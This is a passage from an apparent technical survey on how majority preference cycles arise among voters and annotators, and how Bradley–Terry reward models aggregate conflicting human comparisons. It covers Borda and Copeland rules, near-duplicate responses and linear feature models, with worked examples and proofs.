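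They also looked for cycles below the winner. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates in the data, five (0.06%) formed a cycle. The impartial culture model would predict about 700.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the result to ideology. People rate a party lower the farther it lies from them on the left–right scale, so they seldom rank the middle one of three parties last. Black's condition requires that nobody rank it last, but a strong tendency not to do so seems to be enough to prevent cycles. In about half of the elections, describing the ratings took three underlying dimensions, and cycles were still almost absent.

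Close results do not necessarily mean that a cycle is near. In the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 among respondents, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party on the left, by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GroenLinks. But extra support for the VVD helps reverse the first result and makes the second harder to reverse. Only the ranking GroenLinks, VVD, D66 favors both reversals, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it.

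The study covers national parties and presidential candidates, so it could not detect cycles among individual candidates in a district. Barbaro and Kurella reviewed earlier research and found only two national elections with a probable cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016. To argue that cycles occur in real data, Liu and colleagues also cite a study of Danish voters rather than annotators.

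### Ranked ballots and online polls

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) tested a new voting rule on a large collection of ranked ballots and reported how many contests had a Condorcet winner.

| Source | Contests | Average number of options | Average number of voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
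| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

The Condorcet Internet Voting Service is a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. The averages in its row cover only the polls that had a winner.

Both US exceptions were real cycles, but a small change in votes would have broken them. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

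Cycles are slightly rarer across all ranked elections than in close contests, because a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first is automatically a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) describes an earlier study of 147 US elections in which no candidate had such a majority. Only one of the 147 lacked a Condorcet winner.

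By contrast, more than a quarter of the online polls have no winner. Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in these polls, and the distinction matters with so few voters. If two people rank nine options and have different favourites, no option can beat all the others, because both people would have to put it first. There can be no cycle either, because one option beats another only when both people prefer it. If the two ranked at random, eight in nine such polls would have no winner.

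Larger polls have winners far more often. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the voting service, for its non-political polls. A winner existed in 83% of those with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. Under impartial culture with an odd number of voters, adding voters makes a winner less likely, so the increase suggests that most of the small polls without a winner owe this to ties and sampling noise. (Larger polls may also ask different kinds of questions, which these figures do not rule out.)

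### Criteria in place of voters

Cycles are more common when the "voters" are separate criteria. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled rankings from sports, music charts and indices of cities, countries and universities. The voters are mostly races, weeks or indicators, not people. To compare the sources, they generated 500 elections from each, picking 15 alternatives at random and drawing 30 rankings with replacement for each election.

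Overall, 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. The share was about 96% for sources whose rankings barely differ, and only 37% for a source that ranks cities by twelve quality-of-life indicators.

Here ties can be separated from cycles. With 30 voters, a pair can split 15 to 15. In a further 8% of all the elections, and 28% of the city elections, an alternative tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6% of all the elections, and 35% of the city elections, every alternative lost to some other, so there must have been a cycle. These shares are minimums, because the other elections may contain cycles among lower-placed alternatives. The 500 city elections all come from the same twelve rankings, so they amount to only one example of conflicting criteria.

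*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The alternatives are models tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and the voters are measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. *Beyond Arrow* takes this as a sign that cycles are widespread, but the search checked every triple of models with complete data under 20 combinations of measures. Three random rankings produce a cycle on one triple in 18, so a search of this size would probably find a cycle even if cycles were less common than chance predicts.

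### Which case annotation resembles

Annotation panels are similar in size to the small online polls. Three to five people often judge a pair of responses, and panels that small can have majority cycles that the population lacks. If 60% of all annotators prefer one response to another, most members of a random panel will prefer the other response 35% of the time with three people and 32% of the time with five.

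Whether the population itself has cycles depends on what people disagree about. Correctness may give annotators a shared order for answers to a mathematics problem, as ideology does for parties. For an open-ended request, one person may care most about detail, another about brevity and a third about tone, which is closer to the city rankings. But the figure for cities probably overstates how common cycles are among people, because a person usually weighs several qualities, which makes people's rankings more alike than rankings based on single indicators.

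### Cycles among whole models

The most accessible data on language models compare whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined seven tables of such human preferences, from Chatbot Arena and other sources, covering text, images, video and search. All seven had a Condorcet winner, and four contained a cycle among the other models.

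Some of these cycles depend on very small majorities. Among eight image generators, model B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52% and C beat B with 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split at two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes. In three of the seven tables, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair of models, so a single vote could decide which model beat the other.

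*Game Arena* (2026) shows how such cycles can disappear with more data. Eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Cycles appeared with fewer games, but the full record of wins contains none. The data are game wins, not human preferences, but sampling noise affects both in the same way.

Even a well-established cycle among models need not be a problem for a reward model, because each vote on Chatbot Arena concerns a particular prompt. Suppose every user ranks models A, B and C in that order on coding prompts, B, C, A on writing and C, A, B on translation. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox with prompts in place of voters. A reward model can still reproduce every vote, because it scores responses separately for each prompt and users agree on each one. Conversely,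 the overall ranking of models can be free of cycles even when the responses to individual prompts form them.

### Why annotation datasets rarely show cycles

A cycle among responses to one prompt requires at least three responses and votes on every pair in the cycle, but many datasets have only two responses per prompt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compare two responses from different models. The developers then keep the three judgements that agree most and discard the item if those three still differ widely. With only two responses per prompt, the data cannot contain a cycle, and the filtering also removes part of the disagreement that could produce one if more responses were compared.

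The problem with longer lists is different, because a small sample of comparisons will usually miss any cycles. Fifteen responses form 105 pairs and 455 triples. If annotators compare ten randomly chosen pairs per prompt, fewer than one in three prompts will have a triple whose pairs were all compared. Comparisons that don't complete a triple can still reveal a cycle of four or more responses, but this is also unlikely with so few pairs.

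Other datasets use no human annotators. Halpern and colleagues used a large one in which several reward models score the responses and each model is treated as an annotator. Each model's preferences are consistent, so any majority cycle would come from aggregating them, but it would reflect disagreement among reward models rather than people.

Researchers have also built cycles on purpose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. It picks three responses whose ratings conflict and compares each pair on a criterion chosen so that the results form a cycle. For example, A may beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 cases. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles in a similar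 way and adds a fourth response that beats the other three. Such data can be used to test whether a training method can learn a cycle, but they don't show how often annotators produce one, because the researchers chose both the triples and the criteria.

Two datasets come closer to what a test requires. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) aims for 15 distinct responses to each open-ended query and collects both ratings and pairwise choices, with several annotators for each item and 31,250 annotations in all. In *IndoPref* (2025), two groups of Indonesian speakers rate the same five responses to each prompt for relevance and fluency, and pick a favourite. Ratings could be turned into rankings, as in the election surveys, if at least three people rated all the same responses, since two people cannot produce a majority cycle. But a five-point scale would leave many ties, since five ratings chosen at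 random are all different less than 4% of the time.

The most direct test is in *TASTE* (2026), where five designers compare four AI-generated graphic designs for each prompt. The test measures how often the majority preferences contain a cycle of three designs, and compares that rate with the roughly 21% of prompts expected if the designers ranked at random. *TASTE* interprets a lower rate as a sign of a weak shared order with individual noise, and a higher rate as a sign of factions that are internally consistent but conflict with one another.

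Five raters are far too few to establish that a cycle on any particular prompt exists in the wider population, but the rate of cycles over many prompts is still informative. A low average would not rule out population cycles on a minority of prompts, and designs may divide people differently from text. There seems to be no good published measurement of how often majorities form cycles over text responses to a single prompt.

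### Three causes of an observed cycle

A cycle may appear because consistent people disagree in the way Condorcet described, because individuals are inconsistent, or because too few people voted to make the majorities reliable. Individual inconsistency cannot explain the cycles in the elections above, because neither a ranked ballot nor a set of ratings can contain a cycle. For the same reason, those studies would have missed any inconsistency that pairwise questions might have revealed.

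Sampling noise is the easiest to test for. Researchers can ask more people, or resample the existing respondents as Barbaro and Kurella did, and see whether the cycle persists. On a single prompt, distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 people, roughly a hundred times as many as usually judge a pair.

Detecting individual inconsistency usually requires the same person to judge all three pairs. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of cases, which gives a baseline. Repeating the questions on another day helps to distinguish carelessness, which should produce different cycles or none, from a stable habit of using different criteria for different pairs. When different people judge each pair, individual inconsistency is visible only in extreme cases, such as a cycle whose three majorities add up to more than 200%.

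A single language model acting as a judge can produce a cycle on its own. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one judge compares three models' answers to the same instruction, and an answer wins if the judge's preference for it exceeds 52.5%. Cycles occurred in all four scenarios, which combined stronger and weaker models in different ways.

One judge's choices can nevertheless come from a mixture of orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model answering the same questions repeatedly may follow one consistent ordering on some occasions and another on others. The combined answers can then form a cycle, just as the votes of several people can. One can test this explanation by comparing how well one ordering and several orderings predict the choices.

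To show that a cycle comes from disagreement among consistent people, researchers need a complete ranking of the same responses from each person, and enough people to make every majority reliable. If people judged the responses in pairs, researchers can exclude anyone whose own choices form a cycle and recount the majorities. If the cycle remains in a large sample of the others, neither inconsistency nor noise can easily explain it.

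## What a single reward model does with conflicting annotators

Reward models fitted to human comparisons go back to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained one and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trace how the method spread in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2019, other researchers used it to summarise text in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT's developers first trained the language model on good example answers, then fitted a reward model and optimised the language model against it.

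Surveys from 2026 still treat this as the standard method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls it canonical, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some work on alternatives as still at the preprint stage. These surveys cover published methods, so they don't show how heavily any particular company relies on reward models today.

The main change is that many methods no longer train a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose developers fully optimise a language model for a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. Its probability of giving response y is then proportional to

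$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO uses this formula to fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Every response still has one number, which now comes from the language model's own probabilities. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as do three of the other six methods that Raheja and Pochhi compare.

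### Which majorities a reward can match

Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a group's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. They prove that when no pair ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. The definition depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the size of the gaps between them, how a gap translates into a preference percentage, or how developers find the rewards. The theorem therefore covers the Bradley–Terry model and every other way of giving each response one number.

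By McGarvey's theorem, annotators who each rank responses consistently can together produce any pattern of pairwise majorities. With ten responses, a single reward model can represent only about one in ten million of these patterns, though the others may be rare in practice.

A model that gives each response one number cannot represent a majority cycle, whatever its architecture or loss. Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, but the theorem still applies. To represent a cycle, developers need a model with a different kind of output, such as a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer.

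Under Liu and colleagues' definition, two tied responses can have any rewards. If we required tied responses to have equal rewards, some patterns without a cycle would be impossible to match. Suppose one annotator has the ranking bac and another has acb. They disagree on how b compares with a and with c, so both of those pairs are tied. Equal rewards for tied pairs would then give $r(a) = r(b) = r(c)$, although both annotators prefer a to c.

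Developers can fit a reward model to any set of comparisons, even if the majorities contain a cycle. The resulting model depends on the loss function.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Fix a prompt, and let $p(y,z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share from the two rewards as

$$\sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

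If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator chooses either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Each time an annotator chooses y over z, the loss increases by $-\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, which is small if y has a much higher reward than z and large if it has a much lower one. Minimising the total loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

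Halpern and colleagues study an idealised version of this fit, in which the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward they like. (Real networks lack this freedom, because the rewards of different responses depend on the same parameters.) They also make an assumption about sampling. For each comparison, the developers draw two responses independently from the same distribution, in which y has probability $d(y)$, and a randomly chosen annotator picks one. The average loss is then

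$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} d(y)\,d(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z)).$$

If the same response comes up twice, it counts as a tie with itself, so $p(y,y) = 1/2$.

To find the minimum, consider one pair, and write t for the gap $r(y) - r(z)$ and p for $p(y,z)$. Apart from its weight, the pair contributes $-p\log\sigma(t) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(t))$ to the loss. The slope of this expression is $\sigma(t) - p$, the predicted share minus the actual one. Adding up the pairs that involve y gives

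$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = d(y) \sum_z d(z)\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y,z)\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_z d(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \sum_z d(z)\,p(y,z).$$

The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of y, the average share of annotators who prefer y to another randomly drawn response. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that average. The fitted model therefore matches every response's Borda score, but its predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong.

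It remains to show that the rewards have the same order as the Borda scores. Let

$$f(t) = \sum_z d(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z)).$$

The equation above then becomes $f(r(y)) = \text{Borda}(y)$. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. If all responses are equally likely to come up, Borda's eighteenth-century points rule gives the same order.

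The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if every annotator prefers every response in one group to every response outside it, because widening the gap between the groups then always lowers the loss, and the rewards grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y d(y)\,r(y)^2$. The condition at the minimum becomes $f(r(y)) + \lambda r(y) = \text{Borda}(y)$. The left-hand side still increases with the reward, so the rewards still rank the responses by Borda score.

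The first-order condition is much older than reward models. According to Halpern and colleagues, it appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, the winner of every pair has the higher reward, so the Borda order and the majority order are the same. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009.

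Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for the training of language models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They attribute the problem to *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Annotators' differing priorities are an example, because the input includes the prompt and the response but not who is judging. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers end up using the Borda rule even when they mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

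### Fitting a cycle

Suppose the annotators split evenly among the rankings abc, bca and cab, and they compare every pair equally often. Each response wins one of its comparisons by two to one and loses the other by the same margin, so all three have a Borda score of one half. Their rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. It would make the same predictions for three responses that people find equally good, so a developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell the two situations apart.

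In practice the rewards will rarely be exactly equal. Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that randomness in training would probably give one of the responses a slightly higher reward. The next stage of training then magnifies this chance difference. If the penalty weight β is 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response against the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With no penalty, the language model would give only the response that happened to get the highest reward.

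When a cycle is less symmetric, the sizes of the majorities determine the order. Among Condorcet's sixty voters, the Borda scores are 0.575 for B, 0.483 for A and 0.442 for C, so a reward model would rank B first, as Condorcet's own method did, then A, then C. This order reverses two of the three majorities, since A beats B and C beats A. Any reward must reverse at least one majority in a cycle, but the order B, C, A would reverse only one here, so the Bradley–Terry fit can reverse more majorities than necessary.

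### Skipping a comparison

The Borda result depends on how the developers choose pairs. Pásztor and colleagues consider a dataset that compares a with b and b with c, but never a with c. In the symmetric cycle, two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, and two thirds prefer b to c. The model can match both shares exactly by making each gap log 2, or about 0.69. The gap between a and c is then twice as large, so the model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer a to c, when only 33% do.

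Response a comes first here because the developers never compared it with c, the one response that beats it. If they skip the comparison of a with b instead, b comes first, and if they skip b with c, c comes first. The same annotators can therefore produce any of three winners, depending on which comparison the developers skip.

This can also happen when a pair is included but compared less often than the others. If the developers compare a with c half as often as the other pairs, the fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer a to c. Real datasets are likely to be uneven in this way, because annotators see only a few of the possible pairs.

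### A majority winner with a lower reward

The Bradley–Terry fit can also go wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the responses abc and two rank them bca. Response a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. All five annotators prefer b to c, so the majorities agree with the ranking abc, and a reward model could match all three.

If the developers compare all pairs equally often, the Borda scores are

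$$a:\ \frac{0.6+0.6}{2} = 0.6, \qquad b:\ \frac{0.4+1}{2} = 0.7, \qquad c:\ \frac{0.4+0}{2} = 0.2.$$

Response b therefore gets the highest reward. If we set the reward of a to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c. They give these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

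The unanimous preference for b over c pushes their rewards far apart, while the much closer vote between a and c keeps a's reward nearer to c's. The easiest way to fit both results is to put b above a, even though this gets the comparison between a and b wrong. The three average win rates are still exactly right. For example, the model predicts that a wins 42% of its comparisons with b and 78% of its comparisons with c, which average 60%.

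*Jackpot!* uses the same profile, with colours as the alternatives, to show how standard training can fail to favour the Condorcet winner. Standard training also violates Arrow's independence condition here. If the developers had compared only a and b, a would have had the higher reward. Adding c reverses their order, although c is nobody's first choice and no annotator has changed their preference between a and b.

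How often c comes up in the comparisons therefore matters. With unequal sampling, the Borda score of b minus that of a is

$$0.4\,d(c) - 0.1\,(1 - d(c)),$$

which is positive when c makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. If the developers draw responses from the language model they are training, the order of a and b depends on how often that model happens to write c.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on the finished language model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.31 between b and a multiplies the odds of b relative to a by about 21. If the original model gave the two responses equally often, the finished model would give b about 21 times as often as a, although most annotators prefer a.

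### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, and discard the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule. Each share $p(y,z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so if all responses are equally likely to come up, a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats. The fitted model then ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win, which is Copeland's rule.

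In the example with five annotators, a wins two pairs, b wins one and c wins none, so a now has the highest reward. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it beats all n−1 rivals and every other response loses at least once. If there is no cycle, the numbers of wins are n−1, n−2 and so on down to 0, and the rewards order every pair as the majority does. No finite rewards minimize the loss in this case, so developers need something like the penalty described earlier to keep the rewards from growing without limit.

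Rewards based on Copeland's rule cannot reproduce a majority cycle either. In the four-alternative example used for McGarvey's theorem, a and b each win two pairs, so they get equal rewards even though a beats b. Response d beats a but wins no other pair, so it gets a lower reward than a.

Taking the majority vote also discards the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%. Condorcet's sixty voters then produce a three-way tie, because each candidate wins one pair. The original vote shares would have put B first.

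Luise Ge and colleagues build majority preferences into the loss in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They obtain a family of rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, which means that the learned rewards must match the majority preferences whenever some available reward can match them.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues that standard training respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Copeland argument gives the same conclusion when every pair has one label and each response can have its own reward, because the only label on a pair is also the majority label.

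However, that argument concerns majorities in the dataset, which may differ from those in the population. In the five-annotator example, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The label for b against c always agrees with the majority, and each of the other two agrees with probability 0.6, so all three labels match the majority only 36% of the time. A reward model that treats many similar prompts alike will also, in effect, average their labels. The averages approach the original vote shares, which would bring back the Borda order.

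### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different forms, with a sentence reworded or the steps of an explanation reordered. These near-duplicates can change the rewards of other responses.

If the developers add a copy of b to the symmetric cycle, they sample from a, b, the copy and c with equal probability. Annotators judge the copy exactly as they judge b. Most annotators prefer a to b, so a now wins a larger share of its comparisons, and its Borda score rises from 0.5 to 0.54. Most prefer b to c, so c's score falls to 0.46. The fitted model now predicts that 58% of annotators prefer a to c, although 67% prefer c to a.

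The copy doubles the number of comparisons that involve b, so the prediction is the same as when the developers compared a with c half as often as the other pairs. As the number of copies grows, comparisons between a and c become a negligible part of the data, and the prediction approaches 80%, as if the developers had skipped that pair.

Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang studied this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* in 2025. Halpern and colleagues report that the paper requires two properties when someone adds a response nearly identical to an existing one. The near-duplicates should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the original responses should barely change. The example satisfies the first requirement but fails the second. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense, however close the duplicates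 are.

The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others in the sample. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest one in the sample to a randomly chosen point in that space. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the example, b and its copy share the weight that b had on its own. If a, b and c had equal weights before the copy was added, their rewards become equal again.

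Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that this weighted fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is robust to near-duplicates, assuming that the share of annotators who prefer one response to another changes smoothly as the responses change. Developers must also choose how to represent responses as points, how to measure distance, and which points to include in the space. Two rewordings may be close by one measure and far apart by another.

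The weights depend on how isolated a response is, regardless of its quality. In the example with five annotators, if c is very different from a and b and so receives more than a fifth of the total weight, b still gets a higher reward than a. Reweighting solves the problem of duplicates, but the Condorcet winner can still lose to a response with a higher Borda score.

### The case for broadly acceptable responses

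Whether preferring b to a is a fault depends on what the reward is for. In the five-annotator example, everyone ranks b first or second, while two of the five rank a last. If everybody must get the same response, b may well be better. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the attraction of the Borda rule, which tends to favour compromises over responses that a narrow majority likes and others strongly dislike. A rule that always followed the majority would choose a even if it won only 51 to 49 and the 49 found it offensive.

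This defence assumes that rankings are a reasonable guide to how strongly people feel. Suppose we measure each annotator's satisfaction on a scale from 0 for their last choice to 2 for their first. Response a gets 2 from each of the three annotators who like it best and 0 from the other two, for a total of 6. Response b gets 2 from each of those two, plus some amount u from each of the other three, for a total of $4 + 3u$. So b has the higher total only if u is more than 2/3.

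Borda's rule in effect sets u to 1, halfway between a and c, which gives b a total of 7. But the three annotators might regard b as almost as bad as c. If u were 0.3, b's total would be only 4.9, and a would be the better choice. If annotators always choose the response they like better, we can't determine u from their comparisons, because these three would choose b over c whether u was 0.1 or 1.9.

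The defence also depends on whether the rival responses are relevant. Response b leads only because it beats c unanimously. If c is a plausible answer that the language model might otherwise give, that win is useful evidence. If c is a poor answer that the finished model would never produce, it is hard to see why beating it should count in favour of b and against a.

Another objection is that favouring broad acceptability can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues call this the classic criticism of the rule. This is probably a bigger problem for a short story than for advice about medicine doses, where it helps if nobody finds the answer alarming. Different prompts may therefore call for different rules, but a developer who fits one reward model with one loss applies the same rule to all of them.

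A high Borda score measures acceptability only among the people who supplied the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about labels pooled from contractors who do not represent the wider population. A response that offends few contractors may still offend many of the model's users, and a majority vote among the same contractors would have the same weakness.

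## Reward models limited by shared features

The Borda result assumes that developers can choose each reward freely, but a real reward model computes them all with the same parameters, so raising one response's reward changes others as well. Luise Ge and colleagues analyse a simple version of this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response y has d numerical features, which form a vector $x_y$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

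$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

The weights θ define a direction in the space of features, and a response's reward is higher the farther it lies in that direction. Training sets θ but doesn't change the features. Each annotator also has a direction, which the developers don't know, and ranks responses by how far they lie in it.

Halpern and colleagues describe a real design that works this way. Developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the remaining layers to produce the features, and train one new linear layer on top. Many developers also train the features, so the linear model is a special case that is easier to analyse.

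### Which majorities can arise

If all the responses to a prompt lie on a line in feature space, annotators can only rank them from one end to the other or in reverse. The larger of these two groups wins every pair, so there is no cycle. (This is stricter than Black's single-peaked condition, which lets a voter's favourite lie in the middle.)

Three responses that form a triangle allow all six rankings. As a direction turns through a full circle, the ranking changes each time the direction is perpendicular to a side of the triangle. This happens twice for each side, so the direction passes through six different rankings. If the triangle is equilateral, three annotators with suitable directions 120 degrees apart rank the responses abc, bca and cab, which produces Condorcet's cycle.

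Longer lists allow every ranking if the feature vectors are *affinely independent*, meaning that none of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Each choice of reward differences then has a direction that produces it, so McGarvey's theorem applies in full. Affine independence requires at least n−1 features for n responses, so a model with 4,096 features can have at most 4,097 such responses.

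Two features are usually enough for McGarvey's theorem, even though they allow very few rankings. In a plane, n responses have at most n(n−1) possible rankings, because the ranking changes only when the direction is perpendicular to the difference between two responses. For eight responses, that is 56 rankings out of 40,320. But if no two of these differences are parallel, the 56 rankings can still produce every tournament. To get an arc $a \to b$, let u be a direction perpendicular to $x_a - x_b$, and add two annotators with directions

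$$u + \varepsilon(x_a - x_b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -u + \varepsilon(x_a - x_b),$$

where ε is a very small positive number. Both annotators prefer a to b. On every other pair, u and −u decide the result, so the annotators disagree and their votes cancel. They therefore do the same job as McGarvey's two voters. With more than two features, the argument works if u is perpendicular to $x_a - x_b$ and to no other difference.

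By contrast, the 128 single-peaked rankings of eight alternatives never produce a cycle, so the number of permitted rankings is a poor guide to whether cycles are possible.

Parallel differences rule out some tournaments. Suppose b is a politer version of a, d is a politer version of c, and the extra politeness changes the features by the same amount in both cases. Every annotator who prefers b to a also prefers d to c, so the two majorities must agree.

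### Conflicts between prompts

Shared features can also create conflicts between prompts, even when each prompt has only two responses, so a cycle is impossible. Suppose the features measure detail and friendliness. The first response is more detailed than the second on one prompt, friendlier on another, and both on a third. Three annotators judge the first response to each prompt as follows.

| Annotator's direction | More detailed (1, 0) | Friendlier (0, 1) | Both (1, 1) |
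|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | prefers it | rejects it | rejects it |
| (−2, 1) | rejects it | prefers it | rejects it |
| (1, 1) | prefers it | prefers it | prefers it |
| Majority | prefers it | prefers it | rejects it |

To match these majorities, a linear reward would need $\theta_1 > 0$, $\theta_2 > 0$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2 < 0$, which is impossible. A developer who checked each prompt separately for cycles would find none. A model with a free reward for each response could match all three majorities, but it could not score a response it had never seen.

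### Opinions balanced around a mean

These conflicts disappear if the annotators' directions are distributed symmetrically around a mean. Let a random annotator's direction be μ + ξ, where μ is the mean and the deviation ξ is as likely as its opposite, −ξ. With $v = x_a - x_b$, the annotator prefers a to b when

$$\langle \mu, v \rangle + \langle \xi, v \rangle > 0.$$

The second term is as likely to be positive as negative, and by the same amounts. If the first term is positive, the sum is therefore positive more often than negative (provided the deviations are sometimes small enough for the first term to matter). The majority agrees with μ on every pair, for every prompt. If the directions have a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the share who prefer a to b is

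$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle \mu, v\rangle}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is above one half exactly when $\langle \mu, v\rangle$ is positive.

The economist Jean-Michel Grandmont proved a more general theorem in 1978. He assumed that, for any two alternatives, a flat boundary in the space of opinions separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other, which is always true of linear preferences. If every flat boundary through some central opinion also splits the population in half, the majority preferences match that opinion. The exceptional case in McKelvey's spatial model requires a similar balance.

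The three directions that produce Condorcet's cycle average to zero, but they aren't balanced in this way because none of them has an opposite. More generally, annotators who fall into three or more distinct groups can produce cycles, while those who vary smoothly around one typical view probably won't.

Even with a Gaussian population, standard training may not find the mean direction. Suppose every annotator gives response c a reward of 0 and response b a reward close to 1, while the rewards for a average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 52% of annotators prefer a to b, 71% prefer a to c, and almost everyone prefers b to c. The mean direction ranks a first, as the majorities do. But the Borda scores are 0.74 for b and 0.61 for a, so a Bradley–Terry fit that compares all pairs equally often ranks b first.

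### Overruling a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues test reward models against two conditions. *Unanimity*, or Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. This is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to rewards. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to match all the pairwise majorities, but only when some available reward does so.

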